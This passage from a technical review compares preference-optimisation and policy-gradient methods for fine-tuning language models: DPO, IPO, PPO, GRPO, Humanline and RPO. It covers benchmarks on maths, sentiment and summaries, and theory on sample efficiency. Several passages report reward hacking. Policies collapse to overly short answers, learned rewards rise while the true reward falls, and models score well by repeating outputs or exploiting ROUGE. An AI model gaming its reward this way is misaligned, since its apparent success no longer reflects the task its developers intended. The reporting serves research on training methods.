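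A larger s saves time because the generating copy can process all of an interval's prompts in parallel without waiting for the trainer. Partly for this reason, Hou, Liu and colleagues adopted semi-online DPO for protein design in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026). Their rewards came from learned predictors, so their results are not evidence about exact rewards.

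The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) |
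| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model by 6.3 points on Math500, or 2.8 standard errors of the difference. That gain was a little over half of online DPO's, and a better result than offline DPO had on the number puzzle or CodeContests.

Fresh samples added more. On Math500, online DPO and semi-online DPO with s = 100 beat offline DPO by about 5 points, or 2.5 standard errors. GRPO's lead over offline DPO is 2.1 standard errors, and that of semi-online DPO with s = 10 is only 1.8, which would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger on the larger NuminaMath test, where all four methods beat offline DPO by three to four standard errors.

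The differences among those four are small enough to be noise. The largest is 1.7 points on Math500 and 0.8 on NuminaMath, each about one standard error. On a third test, AMC23, the standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, too large to distinguish any of the trained models from one another. The results show no sign that sampling after every update is better than sampling after every hundred.

These standard errors come from 50 sampled answers to each problem, not from repeated training runs. They also look too large for an average over 50 samples, because with 500 problems, random variation in the answers would produce a standard error of at most 0.3 points. The reported figures are probably the spread of scores across single passes through the test. Variation between training runs is then the larger unknown. If it resembled the standard deviation of 0.61 points that Li found for repeated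 DPO runs on a smaller model, the five-point gap would be too large to attribute to that variation, but the ranking of the top four would still be uncertain.

### Why online DPO and GRPO finish so close together

The team ran neither PPO nor IPO, so GRPO has to stand in for PPO, though the version they used differs a lot from PPO. It omits the division by the group's standard deviation and makes only one update on each batch of samples. The ratio that PPO clips is always 1 at the first update, so the clip never took effect. The resulting method is almost RLOO, with every advantage multiplied by 7/8 when there are eight responses per prompt.

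Online DPO also differed from ordinary DPO in that the team updated the reference model together with the generating copy. At s = 1, if the trainer copies the policy just before each update, the policy and the reference are identical and the margin m is zero. DPO's weight σ(−βm) is then one half at every update, so each update raises the log-probability of one correct response and lowers that of one wrong response by a fixed amount.

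GRPO does nearly the same. If k of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 − k/8 and each wrong one has −k/8. The update is k(8 − k)/8 times the difference between the average gradient for correct responses and the average gradient for wrong ones. A random DPO pair from the same eight responses gives, on average, β/2 times the same difference. On any one problem, the two methods push the policy in the same expected direction, apart from GRPO's very small KL penalty.

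GRPO and DPO differ in how much weight they give each problem. GRPO gives a weight of 2 to a problem with four correct responses out of eight and 0.875 to a problem with one, while DPO weights all usable problems equally. DPO is also noisier, because it trains on only two of the responses. The Meta team tried reducing that noise by pairing every correct response with every wrong one, but it made no substantial difference.

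IPO would also give the same direction. At a margin of zero, its gradient is 1/β times the difference between the two responses, while DPO's is β/2 times that difference. So if the reference model follows the policy closely, the choice between DPO and IPO mostly changes the step size. IPO's target matters only if the reference stays fixed long enough for the margin to approach that target.

This calculation applies exactly only at s = 1. At s = 100 the margin has time to grow and DPO's logistic loss can affect training, yet the Math500 score was as good. The loss therefore seems to matter much less here than whether the samples are reasonably recent. The code results of Yamashita and colleagues, in which DPO on fresh pairs came close to GRPO, also suggest this.

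Offline DPO kept the starting model as its reference throughout, while the semi-online and online versions updated theirs. Some of the five-point gap could therefore come from updating the reference rather than from fresh samples. A run with stored responses and an updated reference would have tested this, but the team did not report one on mathematics.

### When responses become too short

The team also updated the reference because responses sometimes became much shorter when it stayed fixed during online DPO on mathematics, and accuracy on validation problems fell as well. Faster training made this collapse more likely.

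The starting model's responses were either very short or very long, and the short ones were more often correct. The pairs therefore tended to favor short answers as well as correct ones. In stable runs the policy moved past this early preference for short answers and its responses gradually lengthened, but in unstable runs its responses became too short to include enough reasoning to solve the problems.

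The Meta researchers call this reward hacking, but it differs from the collapse on the number puzzle, where a learned reward model scored wrong answers too highly. In this case, the checker kept scoring correctly and the reward itself fell. An exact reward can prevent scoring errors, but a policy can still learn a misleading pattern from correct labels.

A fixed reference made training less stable, even though its purpose is to keep the policy near its starting point. In DPO, the reference only changes how much weight a pair gets, and the loss doesn't directly penalise drift in new responses the way PPO's KL penalty does.

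A change to the Adam optimiser also helped. Adam rescales gradients, so it can turn tiny, noisy ones into full-sized steps. To limit this, the team raised a small constant in Adam's formula from 0.00000001, the value they used on chat tasks, to 0.0001.

Unlike in the code experiments, the probability of the chosen responses fell little during training, and adding an SFT term to keep it up brought no benefit. The chosen responses were already likely under the policy because a recent version of it had generated them, whereas many of those for the APPS code problems came from human programmers.

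### The Humanline argument

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that fresh samples are not essential, because a modified loss can get the same benefit from older or stored responses. They base the argument on prospect theory, a model of how people judge uncertain outcomes.

People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 20% chance of winning 100 dollars feels like 30%, while a 60% chance of winning 50 dollars feels like 50%. They treat a model's response as a similar kind of outcome, with log(π/π₀) as the size of the gain or loss. They argue that to be useful to people, a model should train on responses in proportion to how often people expect it to produce them. Fresh samples from the model roughly match those proportions, but responses from another model may not.

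They also prove that PPO's clip is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates this distortion of probability. If PPO and GRPO succeed because they already reflect human perception, the source of the data should not matter as long as training applies the same distortion. Their "humanline" versions of DPO and GRPO make two changes:

- Every k updates, the reference model receives the policy's weights from just before the latest update.
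- Before computing the loss, the trainer limits each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to the range from 0.22 to 4.48.

#### The test on mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and for format. In the standard run, the policy generated new responses at every step. In two other runs it generated 64 times as many responses once every 64 steps, so the total amount of data stayed the same.

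Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with the older samples. The humanline version matched the standard run's reward within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both scored 59.3% on Math500, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points each. If that uncertainty is a standard error, the true scores could still differ by about 5 points, which is as large as the gap between offline and online DPO in the Meta experiment.

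The policy kept generating responses, so this was not a test on a fixed dataset. In the Meta team's terms, the setup had s = 64. That team's DPO had already matched online training at s = 100 without the new clip, although it did update the reference. The humanline result therefore supports the claim that GRPO can tolerate a delay more strongly than the claim that offline training on checked mathematics can match online training.

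The explanation from human perception is also hard to apply here, because a program decides which answers are correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant to mathematical correctness, but suggest that it may still matter because the reasoning is in ordinary language. They also assume, without testing, that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes.

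The moving reference is a simpler possible explanation. Liu and colleagues describe a form of GRPO in which the reference is also the denominator of the clipped ratio. If the reference stays fixed for 64 steps, the clip may block further changes to the probabilities of many tokens. Updating it every 12 to 24 steps lets those probabilities change again. Updating it at every step made the reward collapse in this experiment, so the interval needs tuning.

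Their ablation on chat supports this reading. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, and without those updates the model did as badly as with ordinary offline training. The extra clip was needed to close the rest of the gap. Xu and colleagues had also found that a moving reference improved PPO on code, so the same change has helped with three different losses.

#### Fully offline training

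The results on truly fixed data come from a task of following open-ended instructions, where a learned model supplied the reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate against a stronger model's answers was 18.1% for offline DPO, 24.8% for offline humanline DPO and 25.0% for online DPO. For GRPO, the three figures were 15.5%, 25.2% and 25.1%. Offline humanline GRPO also took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

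The score still depended on which model wrote the stored responses. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, humanline DPO scored 67.5% on responses from a smaller Gemma model, about the same as online DPO's 66.5%. On responses to the same prompts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored only 56.3%.

Liu and colleagues found that training on the quarter of the data to which the starting model gave the lowest probability produced significantly worse results than training on the rest. The typical token in that quarter had a probability below about 70%. On a checkable task, researchers could use the same measure before training to flag stored solutions that may not help. It would have been especially informative for the correct but unhelpful answers in the DPO code experiments and in the GPT-4o-mini pairs on Countdown.

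## How many comparisons each route needs

When people label the pairs, each comparison takes time and money, so a method that needs fewer of them has an advantage. Theorists can study this without running a language model. They define the true reward themselves, so they can calculate exactly how far each method ends up from the best policy.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then optimises the policy against it. The paper attributes the difference between the two methods to limits on what each model can represent and to the limits of finite data. Its results concern the order of the steps, so we can learn little from them about the effects of PPO's clip, value network or batch size.

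### Unlimited data and perfect optimisation

Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and every optimisation succeeds. RLHF and DPO then both reach the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy.

If only the reward model is adequate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, while DPO picks the available policy that best fits the labels. If only the policy is adequate, DPO does at least as well, because RLHF optimises the wrong reward. If neither is adequate, either method can do better.

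A single small dataset can produce all these outcomes. Three responses have true rewards of 3.04, 0.85 and 0, so the middle one loses to the best 90% of the time and beats the worst 70% of the time. The dataset has twice as many comparisons between the middle and worst responses as between the middle and best, and none between the best and worst. The reference policy is uniform, so its average reward is 1.30, and β is 0.1.

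A full model has a separate adjustable number for each response. A "middle only" model can raise or lower the middle response but has to treat the other two alike, and a "best only" model has the same limit but adjusts the best response instead. The table gives the hand-calculated average reward after training.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 3.04 | 3.04 |
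| Full | Middle only | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Middle only | Full | 1.30 | 3.04 |
| Best only | Middle only | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Middle only | Best only | 1.30 | 3.04 |
| Middle only | Middle only | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The middle response wins exactly half of its comparisons in this dataset, so the data don't push a "middle only" reward model or DPO policy to move it in either direction. Gopalan and colleagues mention another example in which DPO with a restricted policy never leaves the reference. In their own three-response test, the policy moved in the wrong direction.

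#### When online DPO wins

The last row is a tie because the reward model and the policy have the same limitation. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy and has them labelled, can beat both methods in this situation. A "middle only" policy always gives the best and worst responses equal probability, so the middle response is now compared with each of them equally often and wins only 40% of the time. DPO then reduces the middle response's probability to about 0.9%, and the average reward rises to 1.51.

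The improvement in this example comes from the new labels. RLHF would reach the same policy if a "middle only" reward model were retrained on the same new comparisons.

#### The same example with exact labels

If a program labels the original pairs, the middle response always loses to the best and always beats the worst, so it wins two thirds of its comparisons. DPO with the "middle only" policy then gives that response a probability of 99.8%, and the average reward falls to 0.85.

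Even with a full reward model, RLHF now also makes the middle response more likely. The reward model's scores have no finite optimum, and gradient descent from equal scores always leaves a larger gap below the middle response than above it, because the data contain more comparisons between the middle response and the one below it. PPO trained on the program's own scores would still reach 1.52. The advantage of an adequate reward model therefore depends on having either labels noisy enough to reveal the sizes of the gaps or the scores themselves.

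### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

With finite data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses and a sparse true reward, which depends on only a few of many features. They show that RLHF needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a useful reward.

The reason is that a language model has to choose the first token before it writes the second. Suppose there are 1,000 possible opening tokens, all equally likely under the reference model, and the reward is 1 if the second token completes a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reward model already has "correct answer" among its features, it only has to learn that this one feature matters and how much reward to assign it.

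The best policy also has to know which openings are promising. If the reference completes an opening correctly with probability p, the best policy multiplies that opening's probability by a factor proportional to

1 − p + p · e^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, an opening with p = 0.5 should become about 50 times as likely as one with p = 0.01. If the policy has a separate parameter for each opening, DPO has to estimate all 1,000 parameters from the comparisons, even though a single feature determines the reward. RLHF can learn that feature from the comparisons and then find the good openings by sampling, which requires no more labels.

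The number puzzle is similar. Checking that 8×3=24 is easy, but choosing a good first step requires knowing which remaining numbers can still reach the target. A neural network may learn a general rule for this instead of a separate value for each first step, so DPO's disadvantage could be much smaller in practice.

#### The size of the advantage

Standard statistical results indicate how much sparsity can help. Suppose there are n comparisons and d features, of which k matter. Error here is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap. Estimating d unrelated numbers gives an error of order d/n, and in general no method can improve on that rate.

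If only k features matter, the error can fall to the order of k·log(d)/n. A common method is to penalize the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. This rate requires that the features are not too strongly correlated. Otherwise, the usual guarantee for the same penalty is only of order √(k·log(d)/n).

The table takes d = 1,000 and k = 5 and sets all the unknown constants to 1.

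| Comparisons | All features, d/n | Sparse, fast rate | Sparse, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.0035 | 0.059 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.00035 | 0.019 |

To reach an error of 0.01, the dense estimate needs 100,000 comparisons, while the sparse estimate needs about 3,500 at the fast rate. At the slow rate, the sparse guarantee is better than the dense rate only up to about 29,000 comparisons, although the actual error may be lower than the guarantee. The case for learning a reward first is therefore strongest when comparisons are scarce.

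It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Ordinary reward-model training has no penalty that favours sparse solutions. The language-model experiments by Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, which is a narrow range for telling the rates apart. Over that range, an error proportional to 1/n would fall by a factor of nine, and one proportional to 1/√n by a factor of three.

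Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the DDO-RM method, cite the result as a reason to learn a reward first. They caution that the separation is "deliberately stylized" and depends on the particular reward and policy classes, so they do not claim that reward models are always better.

### Coverage and the curvature of the loss

The number of comparisons is only part of what determines DPO's and IPO's error. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive a bound that applies to both methods. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark policy π\*, which has the lowest possible loss on every kind of pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, this benchmark is the best policy for the penalised reward. The bound is

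average KL(π\* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) · (Cε/c).

- ε is how far the trained policy's expected loss is above the benchmark's. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- C measures coverage. It limits how much larger the squared error in the implicit reward can be on the benchmark's responses than on the data.
- c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the margin moves away from its best value.
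- R is the largest margin that the policy can have in either direction.

If ε shrinks like 1/√n, the first two terms shrink like n^(−1/4), and halving them takes 16 times as many comparisons. This is an upper limit, so real training may improve faster.

Poor coverage can increase the number of comparisons needed just as much. If the benchmark nearly always gives an answer that makes up 1% of the data, C can be as large as about 100, which makes the second term ten times the first. If the data omit a response and the policy can score it freely, C is infinite, and more comparisons of the same responses do not help, as in the earlier example of the missing third response.

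#### Fresh text without fresh labels

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, restate a related theorem by Song and colleagues that, to guarantee the best policy, DPO and IPO need data covering every policy training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best one. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration. But when the reward is learned, exploring produces new scores from the same reward model and no new information about the true reward.

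The hybrid method HyPO, which Raheja and Pochhi also describe, suggests a better explanation. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty that discourages the policy from drifting to responses outside the data. Measuring the penalty requires fresh samples but no new labels.

#### Why curvature favours IPO

IPO's squared loss has the same curvature at every margin. The curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows, so at large margins a big change in the policy hardly changes the loss. A policy can therefore have a low loss and still be far from the benchmark. Exact labels make this worse, because training DPO on them keeps widening the margin.

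Agarwal and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each loss at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They wrote the squared loss as (βm − 1)², which sets the target margin at 1/β instead of 1/(2β). A language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the summaries with the SFT model's for quality and conciseness. DPO did best at β = 0.1, while the squared loss gave similar results at all three values.

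| | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference over the SFT model | Peaked at about 2,000 steps, then collapsed | Peaked after a similar time and stayed stable |
| Average margin at the end | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature at the end, per unit of βm | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

Both losses lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries, IPO mildly and DPO very steeply. IPO and DPO improved at a similar rate at first, so much of IPO's advantage was that it did not require stopping training at the right moment. Replacing the SFT reference with a uniform one made IPO slightly but consistently worse.

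The measurements agree with the theory only on the direction of the effect. With a margin of 73, the factor e^R exceeds 10³¹, so the bound places no useful limit on DPO's error. The experiment also used a language model as the judge, so it could not measure error against an exact reward.

The theory's assumptions also fit some exact labels better than others. For IPO, they require that a single policy can meet the target for every pair. This is possible for the puzzle's pairs of correct and wrong answers, but not for three strictly ranked responses. Agarwal and colleagues extend the bound to cases where the assumption holds approximately. For DPO with exact labels, the best margin is the largest one the limit R allows, so even the benchmark depends on R.

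### Three costs that "sample use" combines

"Sample efficiency" may refer to how many labelled comparisons, calls to the true reward or generated texts a method uses. The four ways of training below use very different amounts of each, and a method that needs few labels can still need a lot of computing.

| Training | Labelled comparisons | Calls to the true reward | Text generated during training |
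|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on stored pairs | The whole dataset | None | None |
| PPO with a learned reward | The whole dataset | None | A new response for every sample |
| PPO with an exact reward | None | One per response | A new response for every sample |
| Online DPO or IPO with a checker | The checker makes them | At least two per pair | At least two responses per pair |

The table counts only training. It leaves out any compute already used to generate the stored responses, and the reward calls made if a program labelled them.

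The sparse-reward result concerns the first column. Once RLHF has a reward model, that model can score any number of new responses without further labels, and the theorem does not count the computation needed to generate them. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) and Agarwal and colleagues point out that offline methods avoid this computation.

#### What changes when a program supplies the reward

Suppose a human comparison costs $1, and generating and checking a response costs $0.001. In the numerical example, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 comparisons at the dense rate and about 3,500 at the fast sparse rate. With human labels, sparsity saves about $96,500. If a program labels two fresh responses for each comparison, sparsity reduces the cost from $200 to about $7, saving about $193.

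When a program labels the comparisons, generating text can cost more than labelling. At $0.001 each, the 2.56 million responses in the puzzle's PPO run would cost $2,560, far more than 100,000 program-labelled comparisons would. An exact reward also removes the need to fit a reward model, so the first stage has no estimation error for sparsity to reduce. The choice between PPO and DPO then depends on computing costs, stability and the quality of the final policy, rather than on the proved saving in labels.

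The representation results still matter. In the example with Bradley–Terry labels, the "middle only" policy reaches 1.52 when trained directly on the true reward, while DPO leaves it at 1.30 however many comparisons of the same kind it receives. That advantage depends on PPO finding the best available policy, which can take many samples. In the example with 1,000 openings, PPO has to find the promising ones, and an opening that succeeds 1% of the time produces one correct answer per 100 samples on average.

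## Sentiment and summaries: tests where DPO and IPO came out ahead

Methods that train on fresh, exactly scored samples usually did best on puzzles and code, but DPO or IPO has often beaten PPO in tests on film reviews and summaries. The earliest of these is the sentiment test in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, where DPO beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward.

### Film reviews scored by a classifier

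The task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews and used the first two to eight tokens of a review as a prompt. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. Four continuations make six pairs, so DPO had 150,000 pairs to train on.

A policy can often gain reward by drifting further from the SFT model, so the final score alone is little use for judging a method. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL divergence from the SFT model to compare how much reward each method earned at the same distance. Their 22 training runs included four values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and four KL targets from 3 to 12 for PPO. They measured reward and KL after every 100 steps.

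DPO earned the most reward at every KL distance, beating PPO with a learned reward and two versions of PPO that trained on the classifier's own score. Rafailov and colleagues show this only in a graph, without final scores, and report no repeated runs of DPO or PPO. The comparison did not include IPO, which had not yet appeared.

DPO can succeed here even though exact labels leave it without a finite optimum, because the graph includes checkpoints from throughout training. A run that later drifts too far still contributes its good early points.

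Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO's value network partly explains its weaker results. A review that opens with "This dreadful" will usually get a lower score than one that opens with "A wonderful", however the policy continues it. PPO's value network has to learn these differences between prompts, and its errors add noise to the updates. DPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to RLOO and GRPO, which also compare responses to the same prompt. It is therefore a reason to avoid a value network, but not to give up fresh samples.

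### How well PPO was tuned

Rafailov and colleagues tested two versions of PPO with the true reward. One used a public library's default settings. For the other, they normalised the rewards, used batches of 1,024 texts and tuned further settings that they do not list. These changes resemble some of the fixes that later raised PPO's poor scores on code, so the second version was a reasonable baseline for 2023. It also had plenty of data, with 102,400 scored texts after 100 batches, about as many as in DPO's whole dataset.

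The KL targets look less suitable. If the SFT model writes a positive continuation half the time, a policy that writes only those continuations, in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. Even if only one continuation in 20 is positive, the divergence is about 3. Nearly full reward should therefore be available at or below PPO's lowest target. With a target of 6 or 12, the trainer weakens the KL penalty until the policy has moved much further than the task requires. PPO's early checkpoints passed through the low-KL region, but none of its runs had a target that low.

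*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) partly answers this objection with a similar test, in which PPO again trained on the classifier's score, with a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3. If that score runs from 0 to 1, the best policy at 0.3 would turn an even split of positive and negative reviews into 97% positive, at a KL of only 0.54. So the sweep included settings that should keep the policy close to the SFT model, and DPO still earned more reward than PPO at the same KL.

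The two tests are not independent, because they share a dataset, a base model and a classifier. In the second test, PPO's result also depended on its implementation. For several measures of distance other than the usual KL, PPO did better with the penalty in the loss than in the reward. Putting the penalty in the reward made the value network harder to train, because the penalty fluctuated.

The sentiment test is still in use. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same model and classifier to study which 175 comparisons are most useful for DPO, but not to compare DPO with PPO.

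DPO's win on this task is credible. The task is easier than the puzzles in that the SFT model can probably already write positive reviews for most prompts, so the stored pairs contain many good answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples mattered little under similar conditions. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would perform on problems that the starting model rarely solves.

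### An exact score can be a poor one

Rafailov and colleagues also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. PPO had to use a learned reward on this task because no program can compute how good a summary is.

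A program can compute ROUGE, a common score for summaries based on the words or phrases they share with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "my boss fired me for being late". The summary "my boss praised me for being late" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86 on single-word overlap, although it gets the main fact wrong. "I lost my job because I kept arriving after nine" is a good summary, but it shares only the word "my" and scores 0.12.

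The puzzle checker doesn't have this problem, because the task is to reach 24 and it accepts any valid route there. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles one acceptable answer, so a correctly calculated score can still be a poor measure of quality. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) makes the same criticism of ROUGE and of BLEU, a similar score originally used for machine translation.

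*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often ROUGE agrees with human raters about which of two summaries is better. They agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. On the latter, a learned reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time. When the researchers picked the best of n summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

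Training directly on ROUGE can make summaries less readable. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), a model trained by reinforcement learning had the highest scores on two forms of ROUGE but wrote the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, cut-off sentences. Adding an ordinary imitation loss fixed this and gave the most readable summaries.

Overlap scores work better when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agreed with human preferences on general instructions as well as strong reward models did. Models trained with GRPO using BLEU as the reward were competitive with models trained on a learned reward, across four benchmarks and three base models. The method relies on high-quality reference answers and on selecting difficult instructions. Reddit summaries suit overlap scores less well because the references are the posters'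 own hurried notes.

### Seventeen methods on summaries and chat

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison by a team mostly at Google, used ROUGE as one of its rewards. It reports more than 3,500 training runs of some seventeen methods on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. It lists IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning as the consistent leaders, and PPO is not among them. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that weights each sample by its reward. Best-of-n cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples.

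In these tests, DPO used new preferences collected during training, so its success is not evidence that it learns well from a fixed dataset. The result fits the earlier finding that DPO does well on fresh samples.

#### The rule-scored runs

In one set of runs on Reddit summaries, the reward was a fixed rule that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. This is the only part of the benchmark where the reward can be computed exactly. Spangher and colleagues plot the results but don't give numbers for each method in the text or report judged win rates for these runs, so the size of any lead over PPO is unclear.

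Even a large lead would show only that a method was good at raising this score. Spangher and colleagues also used ROUGE and the reward to select the best runs, so the selection could not filter out summaries that exploited ROUGE's weaknesses.

Each method had three settings to tune, with three values for each. PPO's best combination on the rule-based reward had the lowest learning rate, the weakest KL penalty and the highest sampling temperature tested. When the best value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it. Some leading methods, including REINFORCE, also did best with values at the edge, so a wider search might have helped them too. But PPO has more settings that matter, and the sweep did not cover its clip range, the number of passes over each batch or the value network's learning rate.

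DPO and IPO both did best on the rule-based reward with β = 0, which is puzzling because in the standard formulas that value makes DPO's loss constant and IPO's target infinite. β must therefore mean something different in this code. Spangher and colleagues describe it as a weight that keeps the policy near the SFT model, but they don't give the loss formulas. Their results may not apply to the usual versions of DPO and IPO.

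#### The learned-reward runs

The other runs used learned reward models, on Reddit summaries and on chat data about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
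| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

IPO was among the leaders only on summaries. On chat it barely beat the SFT model and scored 8 points below PPO, so "consistently top-performing" overstates its results. Online DPO beat PPO on both tasks, by 11 and 10 points. Each lead is a little over two standard errors if we treat the win rates as independent.

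Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 58%, and one of 97.5% as 69%, so the real gap between PPO and DPO on summaries could be much larger than the measured 11 points. But random mistakes would cap the expected score at 70%, and GRPO scored 75%. That could be luck, or the judge may be biased towards some feature of the trained models' style, which could change the ranking.

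Spangher and colleagues also warn that some models earned high rewards by repeating the same output. They argue that PPO did poorly because its clip and the KL penalty together restrict the policy too much. The benchmark does not include the runs with different clip ranges needed to test this explanation.

### The same methods at different model sizes

Spangher and colleagues used one policy size throughout. Li, who compared the 20 preference losses discussed earlier, also varied the size. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with checkable answers, using OXRL, a framework that runs every method on the same code. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers. The eight main methods did not include PPO, so GRPO again represents policy gradients.

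The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. In the last column, the evaluator accepted more answer formats.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
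| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among the trained models in the table at the two smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters. Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking and attributes it to model size. The 7B runs trained only a small set of added parameters, but training the 3B model the same way made little difference.

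With flexible scoring, shown in the last column, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO is only 0.7 points above SFT. This suggests that much of SimPO's apparent advantage comes from writing answers in the expected format. Formatting had an even larger effect at 3B, where the starting model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring. An exact checker is reliable only for answers it can parse, so a method can gain many points by learning the expected format.

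GRPO led at 1.5 billion parameters, but it beat SFT by only 3.6 points and took 2.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 0.33 for DPO and 0.23 for SFT. Its lead disappeared on the harder MATH benchmark, whose 5,000 problems none of the models had trained on. SFT, DPO, GRPO, SimPO and another preference method all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% there. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this test shows no difference between them.

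### One change at a time

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the loss, the source of the responses and the source of the reward separately. As in the sentiment test, a trained network defined the true reward. This network was an NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters, and the policies were Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

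Their framework, RPO, trains the policy so that its implicit reward gap, βm, matches a target gap. DPO amounts to using an infinite target, and IPO amounts to using a squared loss with the same finite target for every pair. The target can instead be the difference between the judge's two scores, multiplied by a constant. With a logistic loss, this gives DPO with soft labels, similar to the fix for exact labels described earlier. With a squared loss and fresh samples, it gives RLOO.

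The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's, on prompts like those used in training. DPO used two responses per prompt and the other methods used four.

| Loss | Responses | Reward | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | True judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Soft-label DPO | Stored | True judge | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared | Stored | True judge | 60.1 | 76.1 |
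| Soft-label DPO | Fresh | True judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared (RLOO) | Fresh | True judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Soft-label DPO | Fresh | Learned | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared (RLOO) | Fresh | Learned | 57.3 | 52.6 |

The source of the reward made the biggest difference. Replacing the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs lowered performance by 21 to 33 points. The learned reward kept rising while the true one fell, as on the number puzzle. Someone with only the pairs would have done much better with offline DPO than with either online method. This is the strongest result for DPO in the study, and it may help explain why DPO often beats PPO on chat and summaries, where PPO must rely on a learned reward.

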